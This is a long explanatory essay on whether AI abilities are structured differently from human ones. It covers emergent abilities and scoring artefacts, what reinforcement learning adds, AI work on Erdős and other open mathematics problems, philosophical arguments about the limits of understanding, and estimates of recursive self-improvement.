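The evidence for a change of structure in newer models is weak. As Krakauer added models to his four-benchmark analysis in order of release, the weights of the general factor never rotated by more than 0.6 degrees in a single step. The general factor explained a smaller share of the variance in mid-2024, which is consistent with growing specialization but could also be due to ceilings on the benchmarks.

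A stronger test would resemble the invariance checks that psychologists use for the Flynn effect. Researchers would need to give the same unseen questions, in the same harness, to dozens of independently trained models from each of two short periods. There may not be enough such models. Krakauer's 39 models came from only seven organizations, and even hundreds of variants of one company's model would not be independent of one another.

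Benchmark scores often stop measuring what they originally measured, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. But this can happen just because models become familiar with the questions, even if the relationships among their abilities stay the same.

There is better evidence for a difference in structure between people and machines than for a change within machines. Human ability groups did not fit the models Ilić and Gignac studied, and in Haznitrama's tests most models failed in different places from people. GPT-5 also had an unusual combination of scores, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The nearest human parallel is severe amnesia, in which a person may keep a normal IQ but cannot form lasting new memories.

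## Whether new abilities appear as AI systems grow

A larger model might do something that no smaller model can do at all, even if its abilities still relate to one another in the same way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called such abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models' results. In one of their examples, GPT-3's arithmetic scores began to climb steeply at about 13 billion parameters. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did much better.

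### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If each step independently succeeds with probability 0.90, the chance of success on the whole task is

0.90^50 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 percent

At 0.99 per step, it is

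0.99^50 ≈ 0.605, or about 60 percent

A steady improvement in the steps can therefore look like a sudden improvement in the task. The table shows what happens if each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

| Chance of an error at each step | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 5 percent | 8 percent |
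| 2.5 percent | 28 percent |
| 1.25 percent | 53 percent |

Small tests make the effect worse. A model with a 0.5 percent chance of answering each question correctly has a 60 percent chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions. If that happened, researchers would probably conclude that it lacked the ability.

Schaeffer's group checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the scores improved smoothly with model size. When they used far more test questions, they found that the smaller models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92 percent of the claimed cases of emergence involved two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option above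 all the others. The group also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

The jump may still matter to someone using the model. A program with one wrong line in fifty often doesn't run, so a programmer gains little from a model that gets 90 percent of lines right. But the critique gives reason to doubt that a jump in the score reflects an equally sudden change inside the model. It also suggests that developers could have predicted many of the abilities if they had measured performance on the individual steps.

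### Thresholds, separate skills and luck

Later research found some jumps that remain when the scoring changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, the measure of prediction error that scaling laws describe, instead of by their size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tests, even when one was large and the other was small but trained on more text. On several tests, including school mathematics and the 57-subject exam, scores stayed near the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, then began to rise. The threshold remained when the researchers used scores that gave partial credit.

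A model's loss can fall smoothly while its abilities appear suddenly if it learns many separate skills. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory in which models learn skills one at a time, starting with those that most often help to predict text. Suppose the second skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. A model that has learned the first 10 skills lacks the one it needs about 6 percent of the time. With 100 skills this falls to 0.6 percent, and with 1,000 to 0.06 percent. The model gains each skill all at once, but its total error falls along the smooth curve of a scaling law. Michaud's group showed that small networks trained on artificial tasks behave this way. The theory is harder to test on real language models because nobody has a list of their separate skills.

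Chance also affects the model size at which an ability appears. Training begins from random numbers, and Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in those numbers. At some sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models learning the task well and others hardly at all. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually. If that share rises from 10 to 50 to 90 percent across three sizes, a developer who trains only one model of each size will usually see a jump at a size that depends on chance.

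*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the same randomness in Pythia, a family of language models released for research. It also directly answers Schaeffer's group, because the researchers measured the probability that a model gives to the correct token, which has no all-or-nothing cutoff. Some abilities still appeared abruptly, both during training and between model sizes. The researchers traced them to attention heads, the parts of a network that select which earlier words to use. By changing a few of these heads in a model that lacked an ability, they could make the ability appear early. This suggests that the model already had most of what it needed and was missing one part.

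A single skill can appear suddenly within one training run, but it is much less clear that broad abilities appear this way. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of training computation. They fitted their curves to earlier models and checked them against later ones. The predicted limits held on four of six benchmarks, with an error of less than 2 percent. On mathematical reasoning, later models kept exceeding the limit.

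A model's abilities can also jump when people change how they use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once users told them to work step by step. The report says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. A forecast based only on model size would have missed the jump in addition. Developers have since trained models to reason in steps without being told.

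### What reinforcement learning adds

Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This greatly raises scores in mathematics and programming. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally.

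Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the chance of success on a problem is p for each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

They average this over all the problems in a test. Here is an invented test with two problems:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt on problem A | 20 percent | 95 percent |
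| Chance per attempt on problem B | 2 percent | 0 percent |
| Average pass@1 | 11 percent | 47.5 percent |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7 percent | 50 percent |

The trained model looks four times as good as the original with one attempt per problem, but the original does better with 256 attempts. This is because training concentrated the model on the approach that solves A, and it lost the one that solves B.

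Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. Six different training algorithms gave similar results. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions expanded the range of problems it could solve.

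Lucky guesses could explain part of this. In one of the mathematics competitions Yue's group used, the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so pure guessing has about a 23 percent chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts. The group therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for most of those problems. Guessing also doesn't help in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

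*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model. The researchers selected 29 school mathematics problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong on its most likely answer. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In another experiment, much of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format. Longer training improved more than format, raising the share of correct answers from 30 to 41 percent over 2,000 steps.

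This method might not reach new problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that the model learns only from its own attempts, so a problem it never solves gives it no successful reasoning to reinforce. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem and gets 16 attempts during training, it will almost certainly fail every time and learn nothing from that problem.

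The model can get past this if it learns from easier problems first or gets credit for partial success. In the 2025 paper *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, longer training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve, and sometimes narrowed it.

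In the same year, Yiyou Sun and colleagues designed families of programming problems that their starting model could not solve even with many attempts. They first rewarded the model for passing some of the tests on each problem, and later only for passing all of them. After a long period with almost no complete solutions, success on some families rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. In this experiment, the model suddenly gained abilities that the starting model lacked, though the problems were artificial.

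Some researchers still hold that the base model sets a fixed limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a formal argument that reinforcement learning algorithms can make no progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answers. The argument is valid, but its condition almost never holds exactly, because a language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability. A solution can therefore be possible for the base model in theory but too unlikely to find in practice until training raises its probability. Suppose a solution requires 30 unusual choices and the base model makes each with probability 0.1. The chance of making all 30 is one in 10^30, so a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would probably not have found the solution. If training raises each probability to 0.99, the model succeeds about three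 times out of four.

The two groups of studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Short training on familiar kinds of problems mostly makes a model more reliable, a little like the Kpelle farmers who could sort by category once asked. Longer training on unfamiliar problems, with some credit for partial progress, can add abilities that were out of practical reach. Most of this evidence comes from small models, since the leading companies publish few details of their training.

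### Open problems in mathematics

An open problem offers a different kind of test, because the training data cannot contain a complete solution. Researchers must check that the problem really is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloging Erdős's problems, said he marked a problem "open" if he personally did not know of a solution.

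Within a year the evidence for the claims was much stronger. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians had worked on the conjecture. But announcements like this leave out the failures, and they rarely make clear how much the attempts cost or how much people helped.

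Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) measured success under fixed conditions in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult from the problems still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It worked alone, without internet access, and got one attempt per conjecture with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

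A score of 3 percent against zero is too small a difference to show that an ability suddenly appeared. A model that could be expected to solve one problem in 68 would still score zero about 37 percent of the time. The repeated attempts tell us more. Outside the benchmark run, Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and these were the results over all attempts:

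| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 |

Astra never failed on problems 74 and 126, whereas the four other models each tried both once and failed all eight times. Performance on these two problems therefore changed sharply within one or two generations of models. The change may still have come from gradual improvement, because a complete Lean proof is the kind of long, all-or-nothing task that Schaeffer's group described. Astra also made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures and failed every time, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 2 percent. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

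The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

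On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. On October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by someone, many of them through that release. OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service.

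The release does not give a success rate. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 percent, but this figure depends on how difficult the problems were and which solutions OpenAI left out. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

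Mathematicians have checked only part of the work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, some because of faults in the proofs. By late November, OpenAI reported in its repository that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

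Human mathematicians make mistakes too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company Axiom Math recently used AI to translate the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous proof by many mathematicians, into Lean, and said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Such translation is also getting faster. In September, Anthropic took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in November it said it could do it in 30 hours. The unchecked share of OpenAI's results may therefore shrink soon.

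A Lean proof guarantees only the exact statement written in Lean. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found the two did not match. Hansen thought the Lean code probably contained a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

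The proved statement can also be weaker than the one announced. In late October OpenAI said it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the model proved only a weak form of existence, which doesn't qualify under the prize rules unless the solver also proves further properties. Lean cannot settle that dispute, because people have to judge whether the formal statement matches the claim they care about.

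AI systems have now solved many open problems, even counting only the results with a valid Lean proof and a statement that experts accept. That was not true in 2025, and it is a large change in what these systems can do.

### What people had not solved and what they could not solve

Solving open problems does not establish that these systems have wider reach than people, because a problem can stay open for many reasons. Often hardly anyone has tried it. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved first were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward changes to well-known methods. Other problems have had serious attention from only a few people, whose failure is weak evidence that a larger group would also have failed. Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath Open Problems* describes a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson,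 who had tried several times to prove it before an AI system did.

Long effort by many people is better evidence that a problem is difficult, but it is still not evidence that the problem is impossible. Suppose mathematicians have worked full-time on a problem for 50 years without solving it. If their rate of success were one solution per 17 years of work, they would have had about a 5 percent chance of failing for that long. Mathematicians have worked on thousands of problems, so some solvable ones must have stayed open through this kind of bad luck, and a list of open problems includes only the failures.

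The solutions can help to distinguish the two cases. Problem 1 in Bloom's list, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so does the set 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős believed that the largest member of such a set of n numbers could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that no such fraction exists. Its argument used linear algebra, and while working through it Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, or regular grids of points, which seemed more natural to him. If a mathematician can understand a solution and improve its presentation soon after seeing it, people could probably have found it themselves.

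Some of OpenAI's October results are harder to classify. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that they included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, which implies that for many problems no efficient method can find even a good approximate answer. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She described the central construction as bizarre and alien. She also said that the paper was too badly written to read without help from AI, and that a more natural proof might exist.

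If experts still could not follow such a proof after years of work and a clear rewrite, that would be some evidence of a mind that works beyond the human range. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the proofs, but they had hardly begun to read them. Poor writing can also make an ordinary idea look alien. Because Lean breaks a proof into elementary steps, a person with enough time and paper could in principle check each one by hand.

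Adamczewski and Bloom also note that their benchmark tests only whether a system can answer questions, whereas much of mathematics consists of finding questions worth asking. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in OpenAI's release were too specific for anyone at the company to have thought of, and they suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this.

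## Arguments about the limits of intelligence

Experts may eventually understand OpenAI's strangest proofs, but that would not show they could understand every proof a machine might find. Several philosophers and scientists have tried to settle by argument whether there is anything humans can never understand.

### Universality

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, has given the best-known argument that people can explain anything that can be explained. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that a machine might find an explanation sooner or hold more of it in memory, but people could always catch up. He divides the argument into hardware and software parts in *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel.

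The hardware part of Deutsch's argument relies on a 1936 proof by the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate all the others by reading a description of another machine from the tape and doing what that machine would do. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory, and so is a person with a pencil and enough paper. Deutsch concludes that only speed and memory limit the programs a brain can run, and that people can extend both with whatever technology an AI uses.

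Turing proved that no computer program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. This limit applies to any AI system that runs on ordinary computers, however intelligent it is.

But a person can run a program without understanding what it does. Suppose someone prints out a language model with 70 billion parameters and works through it by hand. Each token takes about 140 billion additions and multiplications. At one every ten seconds, without sleep, that would take about 44,000 years per token, and the person might not understand the finished answer. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with an imaginary man who answers questions in Chinese by following an English rulebook but understands no Chinese. Some critics replied that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. This doesn't help Deutsch, because the understanding would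 then depend on a program that someone else supplied.

Allowing unlimited time also makes it too easy to show that two minds have the same reach. A person with no mathematical talent could find any proof that exists in Lean by writing out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking each one. If "any amount of time and notes" is taken literally, the greatest mathematician could solve no more than a careful clerk, at least among problems with a checkable answer. But nobody could finish such a search, since 50 symbols give 50^1000, or about 10^1,699, strings of a thousand characters. Bostrom could therefore accept universality and still maintain that quality matters, because his claim was about what people can't do in practice.

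*Are Human Brains Universal?*, a post on LessWrong, asks whether a superintelligence could do anything useful that human civilization could never do within the expected lifetime of the universe. Chimpanzees could never launch a rocket, however long they had, but the post's author can't think of a similar example for people. The author expects a superintelligence to have a larger memory and to follow many lines of thought at once, and so to solve in a reasonable time some problems that would take people centuries. This would make it much faster than people, but wouldn't let it solve problems they never could. The post also allows that a larger working memory might make room for ideas too big for a human brain, which would weaken the argument that the difference is only one of speed.

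Another weakness of the hardware argument is that it seems to apply to apes as well. Deutsch accepts this, and guesses that someone who could rewire an ape's neurons in enough detail could install a human mind in its brain. If so, apes have narrower reach because of their software, and the universality of brain hardware doesn't show that human software has no gaps. Deutsch thinks human minds became universal in a single jump, when they acquired the ability to create explanations. But nobody has proved that one kind of mind can find every explanation, and Turing's proof shows only that one machine can run every program.

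Patel challenged Deutsch with a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driver's license. He asked how all people can be universal explainers if these people can't explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that so many people can't have defective hardware. He said they lack certain knowledge and habits, which they could acquire if they wanted to enough, as his relatives learned new languages after being forced to migrate.

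The studies of unschooled farmers give this reply some support, since many farmers could reason in ways they didn't normally use. But Deutsch offers no evidence that everyone above the level of brain damage could learn quantum computing. His view also requires a sharp boundary between universal minds and other minds. Human abilities vary gradually, and nobody has found a level of ability above which extra time makes up for every difference.

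### Truths closed to human minds

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people can never understand how brains produce consciousness. In his terms, our minds are "cognitively closed" to the theory that explains it, meaning that our ways of forming concepts can't lead us to understand that theory. We observe experiences only by introspection and neurons only by examining brains. McGinn thought that reasoning from either kind of observation only produces more concepts of the same kind, so we can never form a concept of what connects the two.

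The astronomer Martin Rees suggested more generally that some of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. According to Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, Deutsch denies that human understanding has such limits. He argues in his book that a world only superhumans could explain would be no better than a world run by gods. This doesn't follow. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't learn it, and McGinn said the link between brain and consciousness was an ordinary part of nature.

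McGinn's own argument is weak at the step about forming concepts. Physicists have developed concepts such as curved spacetime that resemble nothing they can see or feel, so observation doesn't restrict concepts as tightly as his argument requires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a monkey unable to solve a physics problem can't understand the question either, whereas people can state the questions that McGinn thinks they will never answer.

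Being able to state a problem does not guarantee being able to follow its solution. If a computer could calculate, from the length of any theorem, a maximum length for its shortest proof, it could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every proof up to that length. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed that no computer can decide this for all statements, so no computer can calculate such a maximum. Even the shortest proofs of some short theorems must therefore be too long for any human to read, and some must be too long for any machine that people could build.

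The four-color theorem is a mild example. It states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. The 1976 proof required a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy, but nobody holds the whole proof in mind. Deutsch would call this a limit of memory, which people can overcome with computers. But some theorems might have no proof that breaks down into parts a person can grasp. A machine with a large enough memory might then understand why such a theorem was true, while people could only check that it was. Nobody knows how many important truths, if any, are like this.

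### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Two leading AI researchers argued publicly about the same issue in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said that general intelligence does not exist because human intelligence is highly specialized. Sullivan (2025) points out that LeCun was questioning the stated goal of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic of building artificial general intelligence. LeCun gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible sequences of moves.

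Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialize to some extent, but argued that a system with the right design can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that human brains and current AI models both come close to this. He thought it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

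LeCun is right if "general" means able to learn every possible rule. A grid of 100 squares, each black or white, has 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible patterns. A rule that sorts these patterns into two groups has to assign each one to a group, so there are 2^(1.3 × 10^30) possible rules. If a brain can store about 10^15 bits (a rough guess), it can represent at most 2^(10^15) of them, a vanishingly small share. But nearly all of these rules are random lists with no regularity to discover, and no computer could store them either. People and machines need to learn only the regularities in the world.

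In his reply, Hassabis treats people and AI models as equals in principle, much as Deutsch does. LeCun's view is more compatible with a difference in kind, because a mind specialized in other ways might handle problems that people handle badly. However, LeCun doubts that language models will lead to such a mind.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Even if greater intelligence is possible, it might not achieve much more. In his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a particular body, environment and culture. He doubted that a newly made human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor would survive more than a few days. He argued that the brain is only one part of a system that includes these other things, so they would soon limit the gains from improving the brain alone. He also pointed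 out that science already uses its own results to improve itself, yet steady progress requires exponentially more effort.

The octopus example shows that a brain needs suitable surroundings, but AI systems already have much of what they need. They learn from human writing, use human software and can get immediate feedback from programs that check their work. Chollet's argument has more force for tasks that require slow experiments, such as crop trials, which faster thinking can't speed up. His point about science is an objection to explosive growth, but it doesn't rule out AI eventually surpassing humans.

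Some problems also become much harder as they grow. The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. The fastest known method that is guaranteed to work for every list requires roughly twice as much computation for each added city. A computer a million times as fast could therefore handle only about 20 more cities in the same time. A more intelligent system might find a better method, but most computer scientists expect that no fast method works in every case. In practice, though, the worst case can often be avoided. By 2006, researchers had found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, which was possible because their problem had structure that their program could use.

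Chance imposes a stricter limit. Nobody can predict more than half of a series of fair coin tosses in the long run. Weather is predictable for a while, but small errors in the measurements grow. If they double every two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by

2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 days

Each further tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days. Better reasoning can't recover information that the measurements don't contain.

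Kaj Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts such limits but points out that people may be far below them. To find room for improvement, he drew on research on human experts, whose skill depends largely on recognizing patterns and mentally simulating how a situation will develop. People learn patterns well only if the patterns are stable and feedback is clear. Weather forecasters and chess players get such feedback, but intelligence analysts may never find out whether they were right. Sotala also cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory can't hold more.

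His main example is the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events. The organizers used the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, if a forecaster gives probability p to what actually happens, the score is

2 × (1 − p)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.5. By the end of the first year, the best volunteers, called superforecasters, scored 0.25, and the others scored 0.37. The superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Many superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on forecasting, so Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than the others. He infers that a machine might predict much better than people by combining only somewhat more factors, and that it might not need exponentially more resources to do so.

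This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters are well below the limit, but weaker evidence about superforecasters, who might already be close to it on some questions. Sotala also treats intelligence as the ability to predict which actions will achieve a goal. By this definition, a machine that considered thirty causes instead of three would be more intelligent. It would not necessarily have wider reach, since a team with a computer model can also track thirty causes.

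### The argument from self-improvement

The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's argument for an intelligence explosion in a more careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010):

1. There will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as people.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a system as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
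4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers added rough time limits and the condition "absent defeaters", which allows for events such as war or a decision to stop. For the second premise, he argued that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, such as writing better programs or training larger systems. Having children also creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend that method to produce superhuman children.

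The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. The third premise needs the most support, because it requires progress to continue through many generations of machines. Chalmers based it on the assumption that an increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, the system produced by the 50th improvement is about 117 times as capable as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, capability never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting point, even if the machines keep improving themselves forever.

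Chalmers defended proportionality by comparing Turing with an average person. He said that a fairly small advantage in ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. But Turing was working when the field was new, so the comparison doesn't show that equal gains in ability would still bring equal progress after the easiest discoveries had been made.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that such growth would probably not last. Good ideas tend to become harder to find. For example, economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A single step that can't go faster may also limit a whole process, and physical limits will eventually stop the growth of computing power. Thorstad also pointed to tasks on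 which performance rose only steadily while computing power grew exponentially. He concluded that a claim as strong as Chalmers's needs much better evidence than its defenders have given.

These are good reasons to reject I. J. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but they don't show that one is impossible. Transistor counts kept doubling because companies hired more researchers. If AI can do research, advances in AI could supply the extra researchers. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder.

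### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate this. They asked whether AI progress could accelerate by itself, with no growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Progress feeds on itself if the following product is greater than 1:

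return to research × boost to research from AI × gain in capability from algorithms

The return to research is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1 percent more research effort. The researchers estimated that both algorithmic efficiency and research effort had been tripling each year, which gives a return of about 1. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and put the third term at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The second term must then be at least

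1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each additional point of capability would therefore have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on developers' reports of how much AI helps their engineers. That makes the product about 0.59, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration, though they think it has been rising.

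A product below 1 can still speed up progress. If human effort and computing power keep growing as before, the model implies that feedback of this strength would eventually multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by

1 ÷ (1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4

compared with no feedback at all. Progress would settle at a faster pace instead of accelerating without end.

The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The paper cites another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure in the formula, with everything else the same, raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the current 9 percent would exceed. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has therefore grown faster than the paper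 assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Even an acceleration might stop early. Suppose two processes each use half the computation needed to train a model. If AI makes one 100 times as efficient but doesn't improve the other, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency only roughly doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that a computer can check quickly, such as making existing programs run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. They call the result a "growth spurt". They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at improving algorithms but not at other work.

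Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff developing AI went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that can write and edit whole files. According to Anthropic figures reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude now writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before Anthropic previewed its programming agent, and code output per person has risen eightfold.

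The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast research is moving. If programming took a quarter of a project's time and AI made that part eight times as fast, the whole project would go about 1.3 times as fast. More code can also mean longer programs or more failed experiments. The company's figures also come from its own records, and outsiders can't easily check what counts as code written by Claude.

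Measured capability has not shown a comparable jump. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the best score on the Epoch index rose at about 15 points a year, close to the usual rate for reasoning models. AI's help may have only offset the growing difficulty of research, or its benefits may appear in later models. On this evidence, AI is doing much more of the work of AI development, but the pace of progress has not doubled.

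A doubling would not, in any case, show that machines could solve problems that people cannot. Feedback of this kind explains only how machines might improve quickly.

### What could show wider reach

Turing's result implies that a computer can compute nothing a person could not, provided the person has unlimited time and paper and may follow a program that someone else wrote. Under realistic limits, none of the arguments settles whether AI could understand things that people cannot. Deutsch has not shown that people can find or understand every explanation, and McGinn has not identified one that a machine could understand and people could not.

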